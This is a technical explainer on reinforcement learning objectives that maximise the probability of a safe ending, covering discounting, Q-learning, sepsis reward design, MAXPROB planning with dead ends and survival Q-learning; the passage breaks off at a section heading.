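# Maximising the Probability of a Safe Ending in Reinforcement Learning

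## Decision processes, discounted return and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or recommends treatments, can learn to act. The agent takes a series of actions, receives numerical rewards along the way, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. This total is usually a discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. Some problems fit this scheme awkwardly. A patient in intensive care, for example, either leaves the unit alive or dies there, so the natural objective is to maximise the probability that the process stops in a safe ending, such as release, rather than an unsafe one, such as death. The mathematics of this objective is very close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning and uses a few standard definitions.

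### The decision process and its values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, and a probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. At each time step the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the process moves at random to the next state. The Markov assumption is that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. The state must therefore include any history that affects those probabilities. For example, if two patients have the same blood pressure now but different prospects because one has been declining all night, the state has to include the trend.

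A policy is a rule for choosing actions, with or without an element of chance. A terminal state is one in which the process stops, and a run that ends in one is an episode. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from time t onward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

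Because the process is random, the return is too, and so the agent maximises its expected value. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The largest Q-function that any policy can achieve is the optimal one, Q*, and an agent that has it needs no further planning: in each state it takes the action with the highest entry. Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

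$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The expectation is over the reward R and the next state s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in s′. If s′ is terminal, the second term is zero.

### The Q-learning update

To solve the Bellman equation directly one needs the transition probabilities, and usually nobody knows them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works from experience instead. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each observed step it moves the entry for the pair it has just tried part of the way towards a target:

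$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size α sets how far the entry moves.

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, the action is to give fluids, and the table entry for that pair is 0.50. An hour later the patient is stable. There has been no reward, and the two entries for the stable state are 0.80 and 0.65. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is 0.22 above the old entry. With α = 0.1, the entry rises by a tenth of that difference, to 0.522. If the patient had instead left the unit in that hour, with a reward of 1 for leaving, the target would have been 1 and the new entry 0.55. Information about endings therefore enters the table at the last step of an episode and spreads to the entries for earlier steps over many updates.

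The target uses the best next action, regardless of which action the agent or doctor took. Q-learning can therefore estimate the values of an optimal policy from records of people following a different policy. This is important in medicine because no hospital would let a program learn by trial and error on patients.

### Why a discount below 1 makes the values settle

Each update computes a new estimate partly from other estimates, so it is not obvious that the values converge. The guarantee that they do comes from the averaged form of the update. We define T as the operation that replaces every entry in a table with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so T leaves Q* unchanged.

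Take any two tables, Q and Q′, and let d be the largest gap between them at any entry. Now apply T to both. The expected rewards are the same on both sides, so they cancel. The best entries for a given next state differ by at most d, because two maxima cannot lie further apart than the widest gap between the entries themselves. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap either. What remains is the factor γ, which shrinks it:

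$$\lVert TQ - TQ' \rVert \le \gamma \, \lVert Q - Q' \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the largest absolute entry. An operation is a contraction if it multiplies the gap between any two tables by at most some fixed factor below 1. Hansen (2012) describes the consequences in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T leaves exactly one table unchanged, repeated application reaches it from any starting table, and the error falls geometrically. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications bring the error below one per cent of its initial size; with γ = 0.99, it takes 459. The remaining error is at most the largest change that one more application would make, divided by 1 − γ, which gives a usable stopping rule. If γ is 0.99 and no entry would change by more than 0.001, every entry is within 0.1 of its true value.

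Q-learning never applies T exactly, because each update uses only one sampled next state. It still converges to Q* with probability 1, provided that every state-action pair keeps being updated and that the step sizes shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. This guarantee applies when the Q-values are stored in a table, but not when a neural network replaces the table because there are too many states to list.

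The last step of the argument fails when γ = 1. Hansen repeats a small example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in which the agent tries to minimise its total cost. Only one state offers a choice, and there the agent can stop at a cost of 2 or return to the same state at a cost of 1. If two estimates of that state's total cost are both below 1, returning has the lower estimated total under each, so the operation adds 1 to both and the gap between them does not change.

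Discounting makes the total cost converge, but, as Hansen also points out, it can change which policy is best. Going round forever at a cost of 1 per step has an infinite total cost without a discount, but with γ = 0.9 the total is only 10. If the only exit costs 12, never leaving has the lower discounted cost.

### A constant discount as a chance of continuing

Textbooks commonly justify the discount factor by its convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists a finite return and the contraction property among its mathematical advantages. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) criticises the finite-sum justification because it gives no insight into what the factor means, and offers an older interpretation instead.

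A discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which, whatever the state and action, the process continues with probability γ at each step and otherwise stops for good. The agent collects a reward due after k further steps only if the process is still running, which has probability γᵏ, so the reward contributes γᵏ times its size to the expected total. Adding up these contributions gives the discounted return. The process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so a discount of 0.99 with hourly steps corresponds to an average length of 100 hours.

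The idea appears as early as Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, which had no discount factor. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry explains that every step carried a non-zero probability of ending the game, which kept the expected pay-offs finite.

If γ is taken literally as the probability that the process continues for another step, an engineer can calculate it from how long the process is likely to last. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* considers a process with hourly steps that has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so the chance of stopping in any one hour is roughly two in a million and γ is about 0.999998. With hourly steps, discounts of 0.9 or 0.99 describe equipment that breaks down within days.

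*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats the discount on a future reward as the probability that the process is still running when the reward is due. A constant discount factor, which gives the familiar exponential curve, then corresponds to the special case of a constant, known risk of stopping. If the risk is constant but its size is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution, the curve is hyperbolic. It falls quickly at first and more slowly later, because a process that has lasted a long time probably has a low risk. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) study an agent whose overseer becomes more likely to stop it as its bad behaviour accumulates. Their model reduces to a constant discount only when the agent's behaviour does not add to the risk.

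In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give engine failure and the death of a living organism as examples of random termination, and warn that a constant γ may misrepresent cases where termination depends on the state or the action. Death in intensive care depends on both, because a patient in shock is in more danger than one about to go home, and treatment is meant to change that danger.

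The hazard, h(s,a), is the probability that the process reaches an unsafe ending in the next step, given the current state s and the action a. The continuation probability is one minus the hazard. If a patient in a given condition on a given drug has a 2 per cent chance of dying within the hour, the hazard is 0.02 and the continuation probability is 0.98. Release from the unit also stops the process, but it is a safe ending, so it does not count towards the hazard. In the method that replaces reward with survival, the continuation probability takes the place of γ in the Bellman equation.

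### Rewards in sepsis treatment

The practical problem behind that method was how to treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. This is a sequential decision problem, and large databases of past intensive-care stays made it a popular test case for reinforcement learning. Almost everyone agrees that the main goal is for the patient to survive, but researchers disagreed about which rewards to use.

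Some researchers reward only the outcome, for instance with +1 for discharge and −1 for death. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls such binary rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification, but notes that their sparsity makes learning less efficient and the value estimates noisier. A stay of several days may contain a hundred decisions but only one informative reward, and researchers have a fixed set of records and cannot collect more by experiment.

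The other approach adds rewards along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) combined +15 for survival and −15 for death with rewards for changes in lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, and in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of several organs. It kept these intermediate rewards small so that they would not outweigh the final one. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a network to predict mortality from the patient's current measurements and rewarded each fall in the predicted log-odds of death. Without a discount, those rewards add up to the difference between the first and last predictions, but with a discount the sum also depends on when the improvement came.

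*Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* used the log-odds themselves as the cost at every step, and noted that there was relatively little clinical literature on what to optimise in sepsis. Log-odds are negative when the risk is below one half, so each extra step in the unit lowers a low-risk patient's total cost, which makes a longer stay look better.

The disagreement continues. *medR* (2026) treats outcome-only, step-by-step and mixed rewards as three standard designs, the first giving +100 or −100 at the end. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours the SOFA score over a purely terminal outcome. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, describe hand-made intermediate rewards as highly sensitive to design choices. They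 learned a reward from discharge summaries, which a language model had scored from 1 to 5 for the quality of the patient's course. They trained every policy with the same algorithm so that only the reward differed. Policies trained on their reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than those trained on outcome-based rewards, with about the same mortality. Policies with similar survival can therefore differ on other outcomes patients care about, which gives the second camp some support.

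Whichever rewards one picks, discounting mixes the chance of survival with the time until the stay ends. Even with simple rewards of +1 for release and −1 for death, γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, a patient who is certain to survive and will leave on the 100th step has a value of about 0.37. A patient whose stay will end on the tenth step, with a 70 per cent chance of survival, has about the same value. No doctor would consider these two patients equally well off, and 0.37 is not the probability of survival for either of them.

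Even with γ close to 1, late outcomes can be heavily discounted if decisions are frequent. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* sets γ to 0.99 so that late deaths count nearly as much as early ones. But with a decision every two hours, this reduces the weight of an outcome by about 11 per cent for each day of delay, and by 57 per cent over a week.

In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) argued that most intermediate rewards were ad hoc, and that their designers typically had not checked whether maximising a discounted sum of them was a reasonable clinical goal. With or without intermediate rewards, the discount factor that the convergence guarantees required made the values "opaque". Nanayakkara proposed directly maximising the probability of surviving the stay.

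## The probability of a safe ending as the objective

Nanayakkara proposes judging an intensive-care stay only by how it ends. One policy is better than another if its patients are more likely to leave the unit alive, regardless of their blood pressure during the stay or how long it lasted. Researchers in control, finance and automated planning had worked with objectives of this form for decades, so much of the theory already existed.

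### Definition and equivalent reward

Let τ_safe be the number of steps until the process first enters a safe ending, and τ_unsafe the number until it first enters an unsafe one. Either number is infinite if the process never gets there. The safe-ending probability of a policy π from a state s is

$$P^\pi(s) = \Pr\left(\tau_{\text{safe}} < \tau_{\text{unsafe}} \mid \text{start in } s, \text{ follow } \pi\right)$$

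and the agent's task is to find the policy that makes it as large as possible.

Because the inequality is strict, a run that never ends counts as a failure. Both times are infinite, so neither is smaller than the other. A designer could instead minimise the probability of an unsafe ending, which would count an endless run as a success. For example, a delivery robot that parks forever would meet this objective perfectly because it never crashes, even though its probability of a safe ending is zero because it never delivers anything. In intensive care the two objectives are equivalent, since every stay ends either safely or unsafely and the two probabilities add up to 1.

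The objective is also an ordinary expected return. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on the step that enters a safe ending and 0 on every other step, with no discount. The process stops at its first ending, so a run can collect the reward at most once. The return is therefore 1 if the run ends safely and 0 if it does not, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_0] = 1 \cdot P^\pi(s) + 0 \cdot \left(1 - P^\pi(s)\right) = P^\pi(s)$$

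So maximising the safe-ending probability is a reinforcement learning problem with γ = 1. An undiscounted return can in general be infinite, but this one never exceeds 1. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

with V* fixed at 1 in safe endings and at 0 in unsafe ones. Here the 1 is the value of the safe ending itself instead of a reward for entering it, which comes to the same thing. If one splits the unsafe endings off from the sum, the equation turns into the recursion with hazards on which survival Q-learning rests.

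Without a discount, the exact size of the rewards hardly matters. If every run ends, and the rewards are a for a safe ending and b for an unsafe one, the expected return is b + (a − b)P, where P is the probability of a safe ending. This rises with P whenever a is larger than b. The sepsis researchers gave +1 and −1, +15 and −15, or +100 and −100 at the end of a stay. With only those rewards and no discount, all three choices would have ranked policies in the same order.

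The two reward schemes can rank policies differently when some runs never end. Suppose one policy ends safely with probability 0.6 and unsafely with probability 0.4, while another ends safely with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. With rewards of 1 for a safe ending and 0 for an unsafe one, the first policy is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. With rewards of +1 and −1, the second is better, by 0.5 to 0.2, because running forever earns 0 and an unsafe ending now earns −1.

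### From gambling to automated planning

A gambler who has to reach a certain sum before going broke faces a pure form of this problem. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage built a general theory of it in the 1960s. Suppose the gambler has $500, needs $1,000, and can only bet on red at an American roulette wheel, where red comes up with probability 18/38. Staking everything on one spin succeeds with probability 0.47. Betting $50 at a time until the money has either doubled or run out succeeds with probability only 0.26, because the house edge applies over more spins. Not playing at all gives the highest expected wealth, but it has value 0 under the target objective because the gambler never reaches $1,000. Dubins and Savage showed that bold play, which here means staking everything on one spin, is best for that objective.

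Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, treated the problem for control systems whose states and actions may be continuous. The state moves within a safe region that contains a target set. They call everything outside the region the cemetery set, and the controller maximises the probability of reaching the target set before the cemetery set. Their examples include aircraft that must reach their destination without a collision in uncertain weather, and investors who want to reach a certain level of wealth without ever falling below a baseline.

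Their main theorem assumes that the process stops under every policy they consider and that the transition probabilities meet some smoothness conditions. Under these assumptions, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains the highest probability of a safe ending. An agent therefore gains nothing by choosing actions at random or remembering its past, provided that the state contains everything relevant. They also showed that this highest probability is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation, which matters when the agent can go round a loop forever.

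Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action from a model of the possible actions and their effects. Its standard probabilistic model was the stochastic shortest path problem, in which the agent minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. This model requires at least one policy that reaches the goal with probability 1. Many practical problems have no such policy, because they contain dead ends that the agent cannot be sure to avoid. For example, a rover may get stuck in sand, or a robot may fall down a staircase. If costs keep accumulating in a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot be used to compare policies.

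One solution is to ignore cost and maximise the probability of reaching the goal. Planning researchers call this problem MAXPROB. In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) wrote it in the same form as above, as an undiscounted problem with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They did not have to exclude policies that may run forever, because without negative rewards an endless cycle gives a policy no advantage.

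Planning researchers had used this objective for some time before anyone studied it closely. The international planning competition scored programs partly by how often they reached the goal, although its time limit also favoured programs that got there quickly. Steinmetz and colleagues found so little earlier work on exact solution methods that they assembled 1,089 test problems to establish which methods worked best. One group of problems simulated attacks on a computer network, with the planner choosing the attacker's actions. The company that owns the network might want to know whether an attacker's best chance of reaching the customer database is above 1 per cent. Because the goal here is the outcome the company fears, maximising the probability of reaching it gives a worst-case analysis. The calculation can often stop early. For example, if the program finds an attack that succeeds 2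 per cent of the time, the company doesn't need to know the exact maximum.

Researchers in verification, who check mathematically whether a system can violate its specification, call this problem reachability. Known algorithms find the highest probability of a safe ending in time polynomial in the size of the model if the agent can observe the full state, but no algorithm can approximate it in general if part of the state is hidden. This is a reason for caution in medicine, where a patient's chart shows only part of their condition.

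### A fast and a slow treatment

A small example shows how much a discount can distort this objective. A patient can receive one of two treatments. The fast treatment takes one day, after which the patient leaves the unit with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2. On each day of the slow treatment, the patient leaves with probability 0.18, dies with probability 0.02, and stays in the same condition with probability 0.80.

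The slow treatment raises survival from 80 to 90 per cent. If V is its safe-ending probability, then V = 0.18 + 0.80V, because a patient who is still there the next morning faces the same prospects as before. This gives V = 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. The stay has a 0.2 chance of ending on any given day, so it lasts five days on average, four more than with the other treatment.

Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for release and 0 for death, and discounts by γ per day. The fast treatment pays off on the first step, which carries no discount, so its value is still 0.8. The slow treatment has the value

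$$V_\gamma = 0.18 + 0.80\,\gamma V_\gamma = \frac{0.18}{1 - 0.80\,\gamma}$$

which is above 0.8 only if γ is above 0.62/0.64, or about 0.969. With any smaller discount factor, an agent that maximises its return will choose the treatment that kills twice as many patients.

With +1 for release and −1 for death, the fast treatment is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the slow one is worth 0.16/(1 − 0.80γ). The better treatment now switches at γ = 0.44/0.48, or about 0.917. If a third designer gives 0 for release and −1 for death, the slow treatment is better at every discount.

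| Reward for release / death | Fast and slow, no discount | Fast and slow, γ = 0.95 | Slow treatment has the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.75 | if γ is above 0.969 |
| +1 / −1 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.67 | if γ is above 0.917 |
| 0 / −1 | −0.20 and −0.10 | −0.20 and −0.08 | always |

At γ = 0.95 per day, the two most natural codings lead to opposite treatments, although they agree completely without discounting. An ordinary discount factor of 0.99 per decision can also cause this, because with a decision every four hours it is about 0.94 per day, which lies between the two switching points.

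Reading γ as the probability of continuing explains the disagreement. A discount of 0.95 is equivalent to a 5 per cent chance, each morning the patient is still in the unit, that the process stops for no medical reason and gives a reward of 0. Under the slow treatment, 75 per cent of patients then leave alive, 8 per cent die and 17 per cent have their stay cut short by this imaginary interruption. If death also has a reward of 0, an interruption is as bad as a death, and the slow treatment appears to lose a quarter of its patients. If death has a reward of −1, an interruption lies halfway between death and release. If release has a reward of 0, an interruption is as good as a release, and a long stay appears harmless.

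Under a discount, therefore, multiplying both rewards by the same positive number never changes the choice, but adding the same number to both can. The codings +1/−1 and +100/−100 always lead to the same choice. Changing 1/0 to +1/−1, however, means doubling both rewards and then subtracting 1 from each, and subtracting 1 at the end of a stay lowers the discounted return less the later the end comes.

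In a problem with finitely many states and actions, setting γ close enough to 1 avoids the trouble in principle. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the state alone, and as γ approaches 1, the discounted value of each one (with rewards of 1 and 0) approaches its safe-ending probability. Above some threshold, therefore, the policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest safe-ending probability. But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. If the slow treatment worked ten times more slowly, with daily probabilities of 0.018 for release and 0.002 for death, it would still save 90 per cent of patients, but the switching point for rewards of 1 and 0 would move from 0.969 to 0.997.

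### Ranking probability first and cost second

Removing the discount also has a drawback, because time then no longer counts. A treatment that saves 90.1 per cent of patients after a year in the unit ranks above one that saves 90 per cent in five days. Two treatments with equal survival tie, even if one takes a month longer and is far more painful.

The simplest remedy is a deadline. Steinmetz and colleagues gave some of their planning problems a limited budget, made the remaining budget part of the state, and counted a run as lost if it went over budget. If the budget is a number of days, the objective becomes the probability of a safe ending before the deadline. In the example, the best treatment then oddly depends on how many days are left. With one day left, the fast treatment is better, because the slow one releases only 18 per cent of patients by the evening. With two days left, the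 best plan is the slow treatment today and, if the patient is still there tomorrow, the fast one, which gives 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.82. For any deadline, the best plan is to use the slow treatment until the last day and then switch to the fast one. A patient who is alive but still in the unit at the deadline counts the same as a dead one, so on the last day the agent has no reason to avoid the riskier treatment.

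Several planning researchers instead proposed ranking policies first by their probability of reaching the goal, using cost only to break ties. They disagreed about how to count the cost of runs that fail.

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) takes the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal and selects the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that reach it. The paper's example compares three policies. The first two reach the goal with probability 0.95 and differ only in the cost of the first step, which is 1 or 2. The third reaches the goal with probability 0.05, but its first step has a cost of −1, which is a gain. The average total costs are 1.1, 2.1 and −0.9, so ordinary cost minimisation selects the third policy, which fails 95 per cent of the time. Ranking by goal probability before cost eliminates that policy and selects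 the first, which costs about 1.05 per successful run, compared with about 2.05 for the second (the paper prints 1.85, an arithmetic slip).

Adding a discount to ordinary cost minimisation would keep the totals finite, but Teichteil-Königsbuch argued that the costs of failed runs would still influence the choice of policy, and found test problems with complicated costs where the discounted optimum was not the safest policy. The probability and average cost of success are both finite without a discount for any policy that depends only on the state, whatever the structure of the problem. However, the equations for finding the best policy require positive costs, and without them a best policy may not exist. For example, if waiting brings a small gain each day and carries no risk, waiting n + 1 days before heading for the goal is always better than waiting n.

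Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, arrived at nearly the same ranking by asking how large the penalty for a dead end should be. For some failures, a finite penalty is enough. In their example, a music fan with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city has to choose between a private jet and a cheap flight with a tight connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. For other failures, such as death on a climb of Mount Everest, no finite penalty seems large enough. With an infinite penalty, every policy that might fail has an infinite expected cost. Kolobov et al. therefore compare policies by the probability of success and, if that is equal, by the expected cost of successful runs. Unlike Teichteil-Königsbuch, they also assume that a run that never reaches the goal accumulates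 infinite cost.

Their method of solution has two stages. The first finds the highest goal probability P* for every state and discards every action that does not achieve it. The second builds a new decision process from the actions that remain, with the transition probabilities

$$\tilde{p}(s'|s,a) = \frac{p(s'|s,a)\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

These are the probabilities of the next state given that the run will eventually succeed. Dead ends drop out because their P* is zero, leaving an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. In the example of the two treatments, the first stage keeps only the slow treatment. Given eventual survival, the daily chance of leaving is 0.18 × 1/0.9 = 0.20 and the daily chance of staying is 0.80 × 0.9/0.9 = 0.80, so survivors also stay for five days on average.

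*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) uses a criterion called minimum cost given maximum probability. It also keeps only the policies with the highest success probability, but then minimises the expected cost over all runs, including failed ones. A failed run contributes its cost up to the point where success became impossible. Trevizan et al. considered this criterion more natural, and it allowed algorithms that were up to ten times faster in their experiments.

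Whether a criterion averages cost over all runs or only over those that end safely can decide which treatment a patient gets. Suppose two treatments both save 90 per cent of patients, and the cost is the number of days in intensive care. Under treatment A, every patient stays for four days, whether they survive or die. Under treatment B, 80 per cent leave after one day, while the other 20 per cent have a complication and stay for 20 days, after which half of them die. Survivors stay for an average of four days under A and 3.1 under B, so B is better by the rankings of Teichteil-Königsbuch and of Kolobov and colleagues. Averaged over all patients, the stay is 4.0 days under A and 4.8 under B, so A is better by the criterion of Trevizan and colleagues. For medicine, at least, counting all runs seems the better choice, because patients who die also suffer and occupy beds during their stay. Effects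 on people outside the process, such as the next patient who needs the bed, count under any of these criteria only if the designer includes them.

The same example shows the error in a theorem from the 2012 theory. Kolobov and colleagues claimed in their Theorem 7 that, above some threshold penalty, the finite and infinite models have identical optimal policies. Kolobov later posted a correction on the publication page of *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, saying that the theorem is wrong and referring readers to a weaker replacement in Kolobov's dissertation. According to the replacement, every optimal policy of the finite model above the threshold has the highest possible probability of success, but not necessarily the lowest cost among successful runs. With a penalty D for death, treatment A costs 4.0 + 0.1D and treatment B costs 4.8 + 0.1D. Raising D adds the same amount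 to both, so A has the lower cost however large D is, but B is optimal in the infinite model.

Below the threshold, a finite penalty does not guarantee that the agent maximises its probability of reaching the goal. Suppose one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and another costs 1 and fails half the time. With a penalty of 4 for failure, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to choose the reliable one. Kolobov and colleagues, who gave this example, knew of no principled way to set the penalty in advance, although a sensible guess often works. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy that was optimal under both the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty models, and the finite-penalty model took at most a tenth of the time to solve. A large penalty therefore has much the same limitation as a discount factor close to 1. Either gives the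 safest policy beyond a threshold, but the designer cannot calculate that threshold without first solving the problem.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that putting probability strictly first can produce policies that are too conservative, since they accept any cost for the smallest gain in the chance of success. Otsubo instead proposes choosing an acceptable failure probability and minimising cost among the policies that respect it. In the first example, suppose the limit on deaths is 15 per cent. The slow treatment is within the limit at 10 per cent, and the fast one exceeds it at 20. Tossing a fair coin at admission to choose between them meets the limit exactly and shortens the average stay from 5 days to 3. No policy within the limit does better, because in this example each extra percentage point of survival adds 0.4 days to the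 average stay, however the treatments are combined.

Random choice, as with the coin, is typical of the approach. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that an agent that only maximises probability does not need to randomise, but the best policy under a limit is often a random mixture of deterministic policies, and Otsubo constructs it in that form. A hospital would struggle to defend a policy that randomly gives some patients the more dangerous treatment to save bed days. The objection to strict ranking is stronger when the stakes are lower. Choosing an acceptable failure rate is an ordinary engineering decision for a warehouse robot that will sometimes fail to deliver a parcel.

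Otsubo uses a discount only to make the limit on failure easier to compute. The discounted version counts every late success as a partial failure, so it never underestimates the true failure probability, and any policy that meets the limit with the discount also meets it without. However, some acceptable policies will fail the discounted test. With a daily discount of 0.99, the slow treatment appears to fail 14.3 per cent of the time instead of 10, so a limit of 12 per cent would wrongly exclude it. With a discount of 0.999, the apparent failure rate is 10.4 per cent.

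### The safe-arrival value

In one kind of problem a discount does no harm to the objective. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train robots that must never leave a safe set of states. Their method needs a backup policy that can bring the robot back to a small region around a resting point, in which a simple controller is known to keep it safe indefinitely. The backup policy must get there within a fixed time and without leaving the safe set on the way. To train it, they maximise what they call the safe-arrival value, which in a simplified notation is

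$$V_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\beta^{N}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{safe arrival}\}\right]$$

Here N is the number of steps until the robot arrives, β is a discount factor below 1, and the indicator is 1 if the robot arrives safely and 0 otherwise. The process stops at the first arrival or the first failure, so this is the reward of 1 or 0 from the start of this section, with a discount.

The robots have deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A policy therefore either arrives safely from a given state or does not, and its safe-ending probability is 1 or 0. Its value is β^N in the first case and 0 in the second. Since β^N is positive for every finite N, any safe arrival, however late, has a higher value than any failure. With β = 0.95, for example, an arrival after 100 steps still has a value of 0.006. Among safe arrivals, fewer steps give a higher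 value. The discount thus does not change the set of states from which the robot can arrive safely. It produces the ranking that the planning researchers wanted, with safety first and speed second, from a single number that standard learning algorithms can maximise.

Speed is useful because the backup policy has a time limit. Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to keep to its lane and a simulated quadrotor drone that had to fly a vertical loop under a height limit. For the drone, the learned backup policy could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a policy designed by hand. Close to the height limit, the figures were 69 and 36 per cent. The safety guarantee comes from a separate layer and does not depend on the learned values. This layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and adjusts any action that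 would make a safe return impossible. With it, both systems stayed safe in every test episode.

The argument fails as soon as chance enters, because the value is then a product:

$$V_\beta(x) = P(x) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\beta^N \mid \text{safe arrival}\right]$$

The first factor is the safe-ending probability and the second measures speed, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. This could not happen in the deterministic case, because the first factor was always 0 or 1, and a zero makes the product zero at any speed. With β = 0.95, the fast treatment has a safe-arrival value of 0.76 and the slow one 0.71, so the treatment with more deaths again has the higher value.

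When outcomes depend on chance, the discounted value is still positive exactly when the probability of a safe ending is positive. It can therefore separate dead ends from other states, but it cannot rank those other states by their probability of a safe ending.

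## Rewriting the objective as Q-learning with a variable discount

A constant discount distorts the choice between treatments because it lowers the value of a late release even when the wait carried no risk. Nanayakkara kept the form of a discounted problem but made the discount depend on danger instead of time. Each step multiplies the value of the future by the probability of surviving that step. A day without risk leaves that value unchanged, and a day with a 20 per cent risk of death reduces it by a fifth.

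### From an expected product to a recursion

Suppose a patient goes through three hours with hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and then leaves the unit. The probability of surviving all three is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. Since the same treatment can lead to many different courses, the survival Q-function averages this product over all of them:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{H} \bigl(1 - h(s_t,a_t)\bigr) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

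H is the last step before release, and it varies from one course to another. Nanayakkara assumes that the hazard depends only on the current state and action, not on how long the patient has been in the unit.

To get a recursion, one conditions on the first step. The factor 1 − h(s,a) is fixed once s and a are given, so it moves outside the expectation. Now suppose the patient survives the step, arrives in state s′ and receives action a′. The remaining factors form a product of the same kind that starts one step later, and by the Markov assumption its expected value is Q^π(s′,a′). Averaging over s′ and a′ gives

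$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

For the best policy, one replaces the next action with the best next action. This is legitimate because the first factor is never negative and later choices cannot change it, so whatever makes the rest of the product largest also makes the whole product largest:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

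The recursion, called the survival Bellman equation, starts from the endings, where Q* is 1 for release and 0 for death. Both expectations are over the next states of only those patients who survived the step.

The expected product equals the safe-ending probability only if every run that avoids an unsafe ending eventually reaches a safe one. The delivery robot that parks forever has a hazard of 0 at every step, so its product is 1 even though its safe-ending probability is 0. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) points out that when runs can go on forever like this, the Bellman equation can have solutions other than the true probability.

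One can also write the recursion for failures. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a discounted failure risk F that, with h for the immediate risk, satisfies

$$F = h + \gamma\,(1 - h)\, \mathbb{E}[F']$$

where F′ is the risk from the next state. With γ = 1 this is the same equation as before, since F is then 1 − Q. With γ below 1, late failures count for less. For the slow treatment, which has a daily hazard of 0.02 and an overall death rate of 10 per cent, γ = 0.95 gives a failure risk of only 8.3 per cent.

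### A single reward and a discount of 1 − h

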